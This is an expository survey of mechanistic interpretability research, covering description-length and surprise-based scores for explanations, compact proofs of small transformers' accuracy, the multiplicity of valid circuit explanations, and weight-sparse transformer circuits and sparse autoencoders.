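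Explanations of single decisions can still be more useful for some purposes. The discussion compared a human chess player with a program that searches through possible moves. The human says they advanced their queen to be more aggressive and plan to bring in a bishop next. The program's output shows that it examined 918,912 moves and countermoves and chose the one with the smallest possible loss. A chess coach can do more with the human's answer, which might reveal a bad plan. But the program's answer describes the method it uses on every board, which a programmer can improve directly, for example by making it search more moves ahead.

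### Structural cost and interpretation cost

Mechanistic transparency sets requirements for an explanation but provides no way to score one. Gauderis and colleagues propose a score in bits that has two parts:

total length = structural cost + interpretation cost

The structural part of the explanation describes which parts the network has, how they connect, and what each one computes. The interpretive part links those parts to concepts the reader already has. The length of the structural part depends only on the network and the code, while the length of the interpretive part also depends on the reader.

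The limit on error applies to each part of the network, so a reader must be able to rebuild every part from its description. This excludes descriptions such as "a mathematical function", which are true of every part and so don't distinguish between them.

Their worked example is a simple network that takes 64 features of an image and scores two animals and two colours. They compare three ways of writing the same calculation, counting 16 bits for each block or wire in the diagram and 8 bits for each parameter.

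| Description of the network | Blocks and wires | Parameters | Structural cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large block | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate blocks for animal and colour, with the colour block also reading from the animal pathway | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Separate blocks with no link between the pathways | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

Removing the link between the pathways in this network does not change its outputs. The removal eliminates one wire and eight parameters, or 80 bits, and shows that the network processes animals and colours separately.

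Gauderis and colleagues prove that the total length is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation. Someone who has the wiring, the parts and the links to familiar concepts can work out the explanation from them, so the explanation contains no more information than these do together, and it may contain far less. If the total falls from 1,300 bits to 1,150, the upper bound is lower, but the explanation may have needed only 400 bits all along.

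### When a shorter description is harder to read

Rewriting a network to reduce its structural cost can increase its interpretation cost. Under the parsimony criterion of Gauderis and colleagues, a rewrite is an improvement only if

decrease in structural cost ≥ increase in interpretation cost

Suppose a network has a structural cost of 1,000 bits and an interpretation cost of 300. One rewrite lowers the structural cost to 700 and raises the interpretation cost to 450. It meets the criterion because it saves 300 bits and adds 150, reducing the total from 1,300 to 1,150. Another rewrite of the original lowers the structural cost to 600, but its parts are so unfamiliar that the interpretation cost rises to 800. Its total is 1,400 bits, the highest of the three, even though its structure is the most compact.

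A system with fewer parts can need a longer explanation when one part does several jobs. For example, a network might store "dog or cat" in one unit and "red or brown" in another. A more compact version might use a single unit with four levels: 0 for a red dog, 1 for a red cat, 2 for a brown cat and 3 for a brown dog. This version has fewer parts, but "dog" corresponds to the lowest and highest levels, and the reader has to learn what each level means.

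Dividing a network into smaller parts makes each part simpler but adds connections between them. If the division is too fine, the reader can't combine so many parts to predict what the whole network will do.

Compression always meets the parsimony criterion if the code for a network's structure assigns shorter strings to networks that are easier to interpret. Shortening the string then never makes the network harder to interpret. But to design such a code, researchers would have to know beforehand what people find easy to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues suggest favouring properties such as sparsity, where each part connects to only a few others. They justify this with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimistic conjecture about human understanding, though their own proofs don't assume it.

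The interpretation cost is the framework's weak point. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have mostly worked on the structural cost. In the animal example, they say that removing the link doesn't raise the interpretation cost, but they don't count the bits in that cost. Researchers could estimate it by measuring how much text people need before they can use each part to make predictions, but that would require the human experiments that the framework aims to avoid.

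### Many explanations for one network

Even when an explanation tracks a system's internal states, other explanations may track them too. Many researchers test such explanations with interchange interventions. They run the system on one input, replace part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

The switch explanation passes this test on the counting program if the tester reads every odd count as "on" and every even count as "off". For example, the program's count is 3 after the first four digits of 11100000. If the tester replaces that 3 with the 2 from 11000000, the program answers no. The explanation also predicts no, because a count of 2 means the switch is off. All such swaps between eight-digit inputs give matching results, although the program contains a counter and a table rather than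 a switch.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. There are many ways to compute this from simpler logical operations. A system could check that at least one digit is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first digit is 1 or only the second is.

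The network had two hidden layers of three units each. A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that carries out a behaviour. The researchers listed all the network's circuits and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. They found an average of about 536 ways to read the units of each of these circuits as logical operations, or 45,543 in total. Separately, they started from two algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations that passed every interchange test.

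Trivial variations, such as swapping the labels 0 and 1, had already been excluded. Most of the remaining explanations were incompatible, meaning they described different algorithms or located the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The number of explanations grew with the size of the hidden layers. The median network had 38 circuit-type explanations with two units per layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

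These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. But when they trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### How the translation can do the work

Reading odd counts as "on" is a simple translation between a system's states and an explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without limits on the translation, any algorithm for a task can be made to pass every interchange test on any network that performs the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

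Sutter and colleagues also tested this on language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm chooses the answer from the order in which the names appear. When they trained a small neural network as the translation, the algorithm passed 100 percent of the interchange tests, even on models with random weights. Those models couldn't do the task at all, so the perfect score must have come from the translation.

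Simpler translations gave more informative results. Linear ones, which only rotate or reflect the activations, scored nearly perfectly only on the fully trained model. The powerful translations also failed when the test used names that weren't in training. Testers can therefore rule out some false explanations by using new inputs, much as sixteen-digit inputs expose the counting program.

An explanation's description length includes the translation that connects it to the model. The rule about the order of names is short, but an explanation that needs a whole neural network as its translation is long. Counting the translation therefore penalises the explanations that Sutter and colleagues warn about. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Fixing ε and minimising the length gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the tester's choice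 of ε and code.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and got results in which it appeared to respond to their emotions. If an interpretability method finds an equally good explanation in a random network, its success on the trained one is weak evidence that it shows how the trained network works.

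### Whether the shortest explanation wins

Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the shortest explanation can settle such conflicts. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different account of a network just because it involves one more unit.

The meaning of "shortest" can be unclear for circuits too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. A circuit can be minimal in the sense that removing any group of its parts breaks it, and still be larger than another circuit that works. Similarly, a traveller may need every leg of a three-leg route even though another route has only two.

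Redundancy creates a more serious problem. Suppose a network contains two identical copies of a mechanism, and either copy is enough to produce the behaviour. An explanation that mentions only one copy predicts the outputs perfectly, but wrongly implies that removing that copy would stop the behaviour. The correct explanation mentions both copies and is slightly longer, so a tester who looks only at outputs will prefer a shorter, wrong one. If the test also includes removing each copy, only the longer explanation predicts all the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that restricting the allowed explanations helps when too little data is the problem, but that researchers need to intervene on the system in more ways when several mechanisms are each sufficient.

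Requiring a network to be simple can sometimes determine what happens inside it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) notes that networks performing the same task can differ widely in which inputs they represent as similar. These differences disappear if each network uses the smallest weights that can do the task, as measured by the sum of their squares. But this requirement applies to the network itself, so choosing a short explanation for a network that doesn't meet it won't change how that network works.

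Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless argue that each network has a unique explanation, which researchers can hope to find. They adapt an argument made by many philosophers of science, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories weren't roughly true. It would likewise be a remarkable coincidence, they say, if an explanation predicted a network's activations at every layer and the effects of interventions without roughly matching what the network does.

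The results on small networks weaken this argument when explanations are stated in terms of concepts. A network has only one set of activations for a given input, so all explanations that predict them exactly must agree with each other. But people need to translate activations into concepts such as "on" or "at least one", and in the small networks many incompatible translations worked equally well. Explanations didn't pass the usual tests by coincidence, but passing didn't show that an explanation was the right one.

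Some researchers respond by looking for all the minimal circuits instead of one, as in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Others think an explanation only needs to predict and control the system. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

When several explanations tie for shortest, the system's transparency score is the same whichever one is used. But the choice matters to an engineer who wants to repair the system, because each explanation may point to a different part. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that reasonable choices of analysis can lead to different circuits for the same behaviour, and that these circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

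## Measuring explanations by proof length and by surprise

Explanation length is hard to measure with human readers because the result depends on their knowledge, patience and accuracy. Two newer measures don't need a reader. Proof length measures how much calculation it takes to prove a fact about a network with the help of an explanation. Surprise accounting counts the coincidences someone has to accept to explain the network's behaviour. Both measures depend on how a network works as well as on its outputs, so they can give different results for two networks with the same outputs.

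### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each was a one-layer transformer. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use attention, which gives each input item a weight and combines the items according to those weights. On average, the trained networks were right on 99.92 percent of all possible inputs.

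The researchers found that the networks attend more to larger numbers, whatever their order, and copy the number that gets the most attention. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one smaller by one, and about 480 times as much as one smaller by five.

They then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Each proof combines a program that calculates the bound from a network's weights with a general argument that, for any network of the same design, the result never exceeds that network's true accuracy. Because the general argument is much shorter than the record of the calculation, the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

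The longest proof requires no explanation. Its program tries all 16,777,216 inputs and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy. The shortest proof states only that accuracy can't be below 0 percent.

A better explanation allows proofs between these extremes. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of two smaller numbers can't push the network toward a wrong answer more than the worse of the two would alone. The program therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list, and one other. The last number needs separate treatment because the network gives its answer at that position. The number of cases grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power. This "cubic" proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every input and still guarantees 95 percent accuracy.

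Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies in all. The even shorter ones group many cases together and assume the worst about each group.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Shorter than cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Shorter, with cruder treatment of attention and of the last number | 2 million | 28.3% | 8,000 |
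| Trivial | 0 | 0% | not applicable |

The last column counts the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. Trying every input leaves all of the network's scores unexplained, 64 for each of 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer parameters unexplained. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that short proofs both require and provide understanding.

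### Why short proofs give weak bounds

A prover has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. For example, suppose a network's score is A + B, and both parts depend on the same quantity y. When y is 1, A is 5 and B is between −6 and −4. When y is 2, A is −5 and B is between 4 and 6. The score is never below −1. But a program that finds the lowest value of each part separately gets a total of −11, because it adds the −5 that A takes when y is 2 to the −6 that B can take only when y is 1.

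The remedy is to add B's average for each y to A before looking for the lowest value, which gives the right answer, −1, in this example. The same trick raised one short proof's guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 percent with about the same number of operations.

A part of a network that barely affects its answers can still ruin a bound. In these networks, one such part is the direct path from the last number to the output. The guarantee fell to 0.0003 percent with a standard approximation for this path, but was 63.3 percent with a better bound on the approximation's error.

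The hardest case is many small errors with no pattern. A hundred independent errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, usually add up to around 10. A prover who can't show they are independent has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they simplified several tables of weights separately and then multiplied them. The worst possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the bound was worthless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

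These proofs also test how faithful an explanation is to the network. One group of proofs assumes that the amount of attention depends only on the size of the number. This assumption was closer to the truth for some of the 151 networks than for others, and those networks tended to have tighter bounds, even among proofs of the same length. A false explanation makes the guarantee weaker, but the guarantee is still true because the general argument holds for any weights.

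### Verification and transparency

To predict one of these networks, a person needs only the sentence "it gives the largest number". That prediction fails exactly when the network gives a wrong answer, so the cubic proof guarantees that the sentence correctly predicts at least 95 percent of the outputs. The proof therefore sets an upper limit on the sentence's error in the transparency formula.

Proof length measures how much work it takes to be certain that a short explanation predicts a system well. A system can be very transparent and still have no short proof of this. A tester who is satisfied with strong evidence can run a network on a few thousand random inputs and compare its answers with the explanation's predictions, without understanding the network.

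A proof also covers rare errors that a random sample might miss. But a guarantee of 95 percent accuracy doesn't show which inputs are in the other 5 percent. A reader still has to decide whether the theorem covers what matters.

### Assuming there is no pattern until someone finds one

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, supported the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs can work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) points out that it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, mathematicians believe that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but nobody has proved it.

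The usual argument for this belief is that no one knows of any pattern in the digits, so the best guess is that all ten are equally common. ARC calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation. It rests on the assumption that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. The result is a best guess instead of a guarantee, and it can change when someone finds more structure.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that one unit in an image network detects curves and passes its signal to another, they conclude that the second unit responds to curves too. To prove this, they would have to rule out a third unit that cancels the signal, but they assume there isn't one unless they have seen it. ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number, which estimated the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were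 much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Since a heuristic explanation gives no guarantee, ARC needed another way to score it. Surprise accounting uses the formula

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits needed to account for things that just happened to work out, such as free parameters having the right values. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation.

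ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate when at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top and bottom halves of the circuit receive the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

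Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

One thing to notice is that the final gate is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this costs one bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so 256 TRUE outputs are now less surprising:

1 + 256 × log₂(1 / 0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

The NOT gates also have a pattern. The two halves have 15 pairs of matching positions where a NOT gate could be. In each of the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one position has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both positions have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits.

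Because of this pattern, matching signals at the start of the two halves are always opposite. When two opposite pairs then enter an AND gate in one half and an OR gate in the other, the results are opposite too. When they enter two gates of the same type, the relation disappears. If the gates are random, the correlation therefore halves at each of three layers, from −1 to −0.125. When the two inputs of an OR gate tend to differ, at least one is more likely to be TRUE, so the chance of a TRUE output rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. The total is

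16 + 256 × log₂(1 / 0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

The pattern costs 15 bits and saves just over 15, so by itself it is barely worth mentioning.

It becomes useful when someone also notices that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, so this adds seven more bits. The bottom half must now always give the opposite of the top half, and "X or not X" is always TRUE, so the explanation is complete.

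| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The mirrored AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

In this case, the best explanation is also a proof, but for other circuits it might not be. For example, if a circuit scrambled its inputs like a good cryptographic function, the best available explanation would treat its outputs as random.

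### How surprise differs from description length

The formula looks like a two-part code, and ARC compares it to the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical score that combines a model's misfit with a penalty for each free parameter. But under minimum description length, "always TRUE" would be enough to describe all 256 of the circuit's outputs. Under surprise accounting, that description explains nothing, because it doesn't derive the outputs from the gates.

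A description's length includes every word, whereas surprise accounting counts only facts that could have been otherwise. A deduction adds nothing to the surprise score, however long it is. The circuit's full explanation scores 23 bits, less than three characters of text at eight bits each. A low surprise score therefore doesn't mean that a person could read the explanation quickly.

Under ARC's surprise accounting, a lookup table listing the facts a network has memorised is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has lower total surprise. There may be no better explanation for a network that stores random telephone numbers. But if a network gives the past tense of English verbs, an explanation based on adding "-ed" would probably have lower total surprise than a list.

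By this standard, people can fully understand a system that is opaque under the transparency formula. A reader needs the whole table to perfectly predict the system with random answers, but there is nothing more to understand about it.

The score depends on the reference class the behaviour is compared with, and there is no agreed way to choose one. The starting figure of 256 bits treats the outputs as 256 separate coin tosses. We could instead compare the circuit with others of the same shape whose gates are chosen by coin toss. Such a circuit has a one in 2²³ chance of having all 23 features in the explanation, and any circuit with those features always outputs TRUE. Compared with these random circuits, the behaviour is therefore at most 23 bits surprising.

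The number of bits the explanation takes can also depend on how common each type of gate is. If three quarters of the gates in such circuits were usually ORs, noticing the final OR would take only 0.4 bits, but each mirrored pair would take 1.4, and the total would be about 25.3 bits instead of 23.

ARC judges whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, then copied and negated it to make the bottom half. Since the explanation accounts for these choices, there is no reason to look for a better one. For a trained network, nobody knows exactly how much selection the training involved. The size of the weights in bits is an upper limit, but it may be far too high.

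### Tiny networks that nobody fully understands

Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. Researchers at ARC studied three recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and update a few stored values.

The smallest has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers, where it only has to find the smaller one. It is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. Its output follows one of six simple formulas, depending on the two numbers, and the researchers checked each formula. They counted the surprise as follows:

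- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for which of two coefficients is larger in four of the formulas
- 22 bits for two formulas in which the coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048

The total is 40 bits, compared with 320 for the parameters at 32 bits each. Rescaling the network's units made the analysis easier and added no bits to the total, because anyone can rescale any such network. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of selection during training, and so counts this network as fully understood.

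The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 percent of the time. Checking every formula separately would have taken too much work, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to cover several at once. They believe they more or less understand the network.

The third network has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The number of formulas grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them all would take far more bits than the weights contain. The researchers instead looked for meaningful units and found that some of the 16 units track the largest number so far, or the largest number leaving out a particular item. This is useful because leaving out an item lowers the maximum only if that item is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number.

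But they explained only five units this way. Most of the other 11 have many connections, and small errors in the approximations grow as the analysis continues. Finding these units would count as a success in many interpretability studies, but the researchers consider their explanation incomplete because they couldn't use it to calculate the network's accuracy.

### Competing with random samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now mostly tests explanations by comparing them with sampling, which is more practical than measuring surprise. Sampling is the easiest way to estimate how often a network does something: run it on random inputs and take the average. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an explanation can always give an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

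More precisely, for every network design there should be an estimator G, and for every network of that design an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. For any number N, G uses the explanation to estimate the network's average output with about as much computation as N runs of the network, and

average of (G's estimate − true average)² ≤ V / N

where V is the variance of the network's outputs. The right-hand side is the error that someone would expect from averaging N random runs.

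As the test stands, the explanation could pass by stating the true average. Tests with human readers have the same problem when an explanation reveals the output. To prevent this, ARC splits the input into a context and a remainder. G receives a random context and has to estimate the average over the remainder. There are usually far too many contexts for the explanation to list all the answers.

The estimate must also be mechanistic, meaning that it follows from the network's structure. Suppose a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs checked. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would include those 100 outputs in the average but still use 0 as the average for the unchecked inputs, until something in the network's structure justified a different value. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no exact definition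 of "mechanistic", as Michael Winer admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026).

Knowing a system's structure helps most with estimating the probability of rare events. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, random inputs will produce it about once in 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million tries in total, and multiply them.

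The principle has had some success on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied networks with simple layers of 256 units. Its method starts with the distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about a thousandth of the squared error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, they had between a tenth and a hundredth. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. ARC has since offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods, starting with networks of this width and depth (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

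ARC had also conjectured that mechanistic estimates could always outperform sampling by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of computation. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved this with a counterexample. The original principle is only that explanations can match sampling, so it remains open.

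Trained networks are harder than random ones because training gives them structure that an explanation has to describe. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling even on the 432-parameter network. Winer wrote in June 2026 that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

There may also be no practical way to find the structure by studying the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its outputs. Winer argues that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, as the structure appears. Winer suggests that the explanation for a network like AlphaZero might consist of the short training program and a series of longer programs, each faster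 to run than the last.

### Explanations that no person reads

ARC expects these explanations to be in a formal language, and accepts that they could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm, rather than a person, would read them. The summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, presents the matching sampling principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", though perhaps not as "interpretability".

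In the transparency formula, this would mean replacing the human reader with a computer and allowing explanations as long as the network's own file, so success would not show that the network is transparent to anyone. But it would let developers estimate how often the network does something harmful, if they can specify the harm precisely enough for an algorithm.

People can also notice problems that nobody thought to specify. A perfect estimator for the pneumonia model in Lipton's example could calculate the average predicted risk for asthma patients, but only if someone asked for it. A doctor reading an explanation of the model could notice the problem with those predictions without looking for it.

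The explanation might also go unchecked, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify it. Developers would rely instead on evidence that the whole procedure gives accurate estimates on average over many training runs. By contrast, a program can check every step of a formal proof, so a person needs to understand only the theorem.

*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, says that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. The post gives less than even odds that finding explanations for trained networks is not much harder than training them, and about a 10 percent chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

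Understanding the small networks let ARC's researchers construct new ones, which no estimate of accuracy would have allowed. After analysing the ten-parameter network, they wrote down weights for a version that is always right. They also built a version of the 32-parameter network that is 99.99 percent accurate. Even their partial explanation of the 432-parameter network was enough for them to design a larger one by hand, with 22 units and 99 percent accuracy.

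## Counting the parts of a neural network that an explanation needs

A simpler substitute for explanation length is the number of parts of a network that an explanation has to mention. An explanation with nine connections is probably shorter than one with 150, and a computer can do the counting. But some parts are much bigger or harder to describe than others, and the count depends on how researchers divide up the network.

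### Networks with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each unit connects to thousands of others, so even a simple behaviour can involve a large part of the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each unit affects only a few others. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

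The networks learned to continue Python code, which they read as tokens (words, parts of words or symbols). Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the network has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 on its own. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent. They removed a part of the network by fixing its activation at its average value, and the search balanced keeping few parts against making few errors.

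A network's score is the geometric mean of the number of connections in each of its 20 circuits, which gives very large circuits less influence than the ordinary mean would. For two circuits with 10 and 1,000 connections, the geometric mean is 100, while the ordinary mean is 505.

The procedure resembles the transparency formula, with the limit on loss corresponding to ε and the tasks to D. But it searches for the smallest circuit instead of the shortest text, and it does not involve a human reader.

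Circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit for a task, performance on that task collapsed, so the network depended on those parts.

Making a network sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But a full description must also include the positions of the nonzero weights, which take more bits to specify in a larger network. Counting connections leaves this out. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, locating each one takes about 11 bits. Doubling the total number of weights without adding nonzero ones adds about one bit per nonzero weight.

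Specifying a circuit also adds to the length of an explanation. Picking out 12 parts from a network with 100,000 takes about 170 bits, more than the 144 bits needed to write "odd number of ones". A person needs to know where the circuit is to check or repair it, but not to predict the network's answers.

### Predicting a failure

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". To find out whether people could understand the circuits, they chose three that looked simple and studied each by hand for about one researcher-day.

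The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a unit or a channel through which units exchange values. Early in the network, one unit detects quotation marks and another registers whether a mark is single or double. Later, an attention step uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the network uses it to predict the closing mark. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, so its size does not account for what the other 32 do.

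Another task is to close a list in Python. The network has to write one closing bracket if the list is flat and two if it is the last row of a nested list, which is a list of lists. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections:

1. One channel is active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention step averages this activity over all the text so far. The network uses the average as its estimate of how deeply the list is nested.
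3. Another attention step compares the average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the network closes two brackets.

A person who knew only the task would probably explain the network's behaviour as "closes two if the list is nested", which takes 256 bits at eight bits per character. The circuit suggests "closes two if open brackets make up enough of the text", which takes 432 bits. The two explanations agree on most short lists but can disagree on long ones. Two opening brackets make up 20 percent of a ten-token nested list but only 2 percent of a 100-token one, which is a smaller share than the 10 percent in a flat list with one opening bracket among ten tokens.

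The circuit therefore suggests that the network will fail on long nested lists by closing only one bracket. Gao and colleagues tested the complete network, and it made this mistake. They also got the network to make the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed on long lists too, so the explanation was useful even for networks it didn't come from.

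This is close to a direct test of the transparency definition. People used the explanation to make correct predictions about new inputs for which the obvious, shorter explanation was wrong. If D contains only short lists, the extra 176 bits barely improve the predictions. But the people making the predictions had already spent a day analyzing the circuit, so the result doesn't show how well someone could predict the network after reading only the sentence.

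Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect such networks to match the most capable models.

They therefore also tried training a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary one, with a translation between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse network's record of the quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary network's activations, the ordinary network became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. These results are preliminary, and even if the approach scales up, the circuits for complex behaviour in larger networks would be enormous.

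### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Searching for the smallest circuit can produce one that works differently from the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with small networks trained on simple stories and again found that sparse networks usually had smaller circuits than ordinary ones.

But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task. Given a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to continue with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit with about 30 nodes did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, continuing with "she" or "he", took about ten nodes. The network had no reason to learn the nonsense rule from stories, so the search probably created the behaviour by choosing which parts to remove.

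Drori also tested sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The searches used only sentences about one man and one woman, in which a circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those found a circuit that used only the second name. Its rule always fails when both people have the same gender, but the complete network was right on 81 percent of such sentences. A reader who trusted one of these circuits would have wrongly predicted the network's output on most of those sentences.

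Gao and colleagues removed parts of a network by setting their activations to an average value. Drori set them to zero instead, because this gave smaller circuits. Drori now thinks that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". The criticism therefore applies less directly to the circuits in the original study, and the bracket prediction held for the complete network. As Drori points out, the experiments show a flaw in how researchers search for circuits but provide little evidence about whether training sparse networks is a good idea.

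### Scoring a dictionary of features

For ordinary networks, many researchers count active features instead of connections. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns the network's activations into a long list of feature strengths, most of which are zero. Its decoder has a dictionary containing a pattern of activations for each feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's pattern by that feature's strength and adds the results to approximate the original activations.

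Fewer active features do not always make a dictionary better. A dictionary with a separate feature for every possible text would have only one feature active at a time, but it would be a lookup table.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose counting the bits needed to send the activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, this is at most about

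k × (b + log₂ N)

where k is the number of active features, b is the number of bits for each feature's strength, and N is the number of features in the dictionary. The logarithm is the cost of saying which features are active. They apply this to activations from GPT-2, an older language model, with seven bits for each strength.

| Description of the activations | Active features | Features in the dictionary | Bits per token |
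|---|---|---|---|
| The activations themselves | 768 | no dictionary | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for every text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying the number of bits needed to choose an entry by seven, whereas the formula adds seven. The typical autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because it restores the activations only approximately and the other two descriptions are exact.

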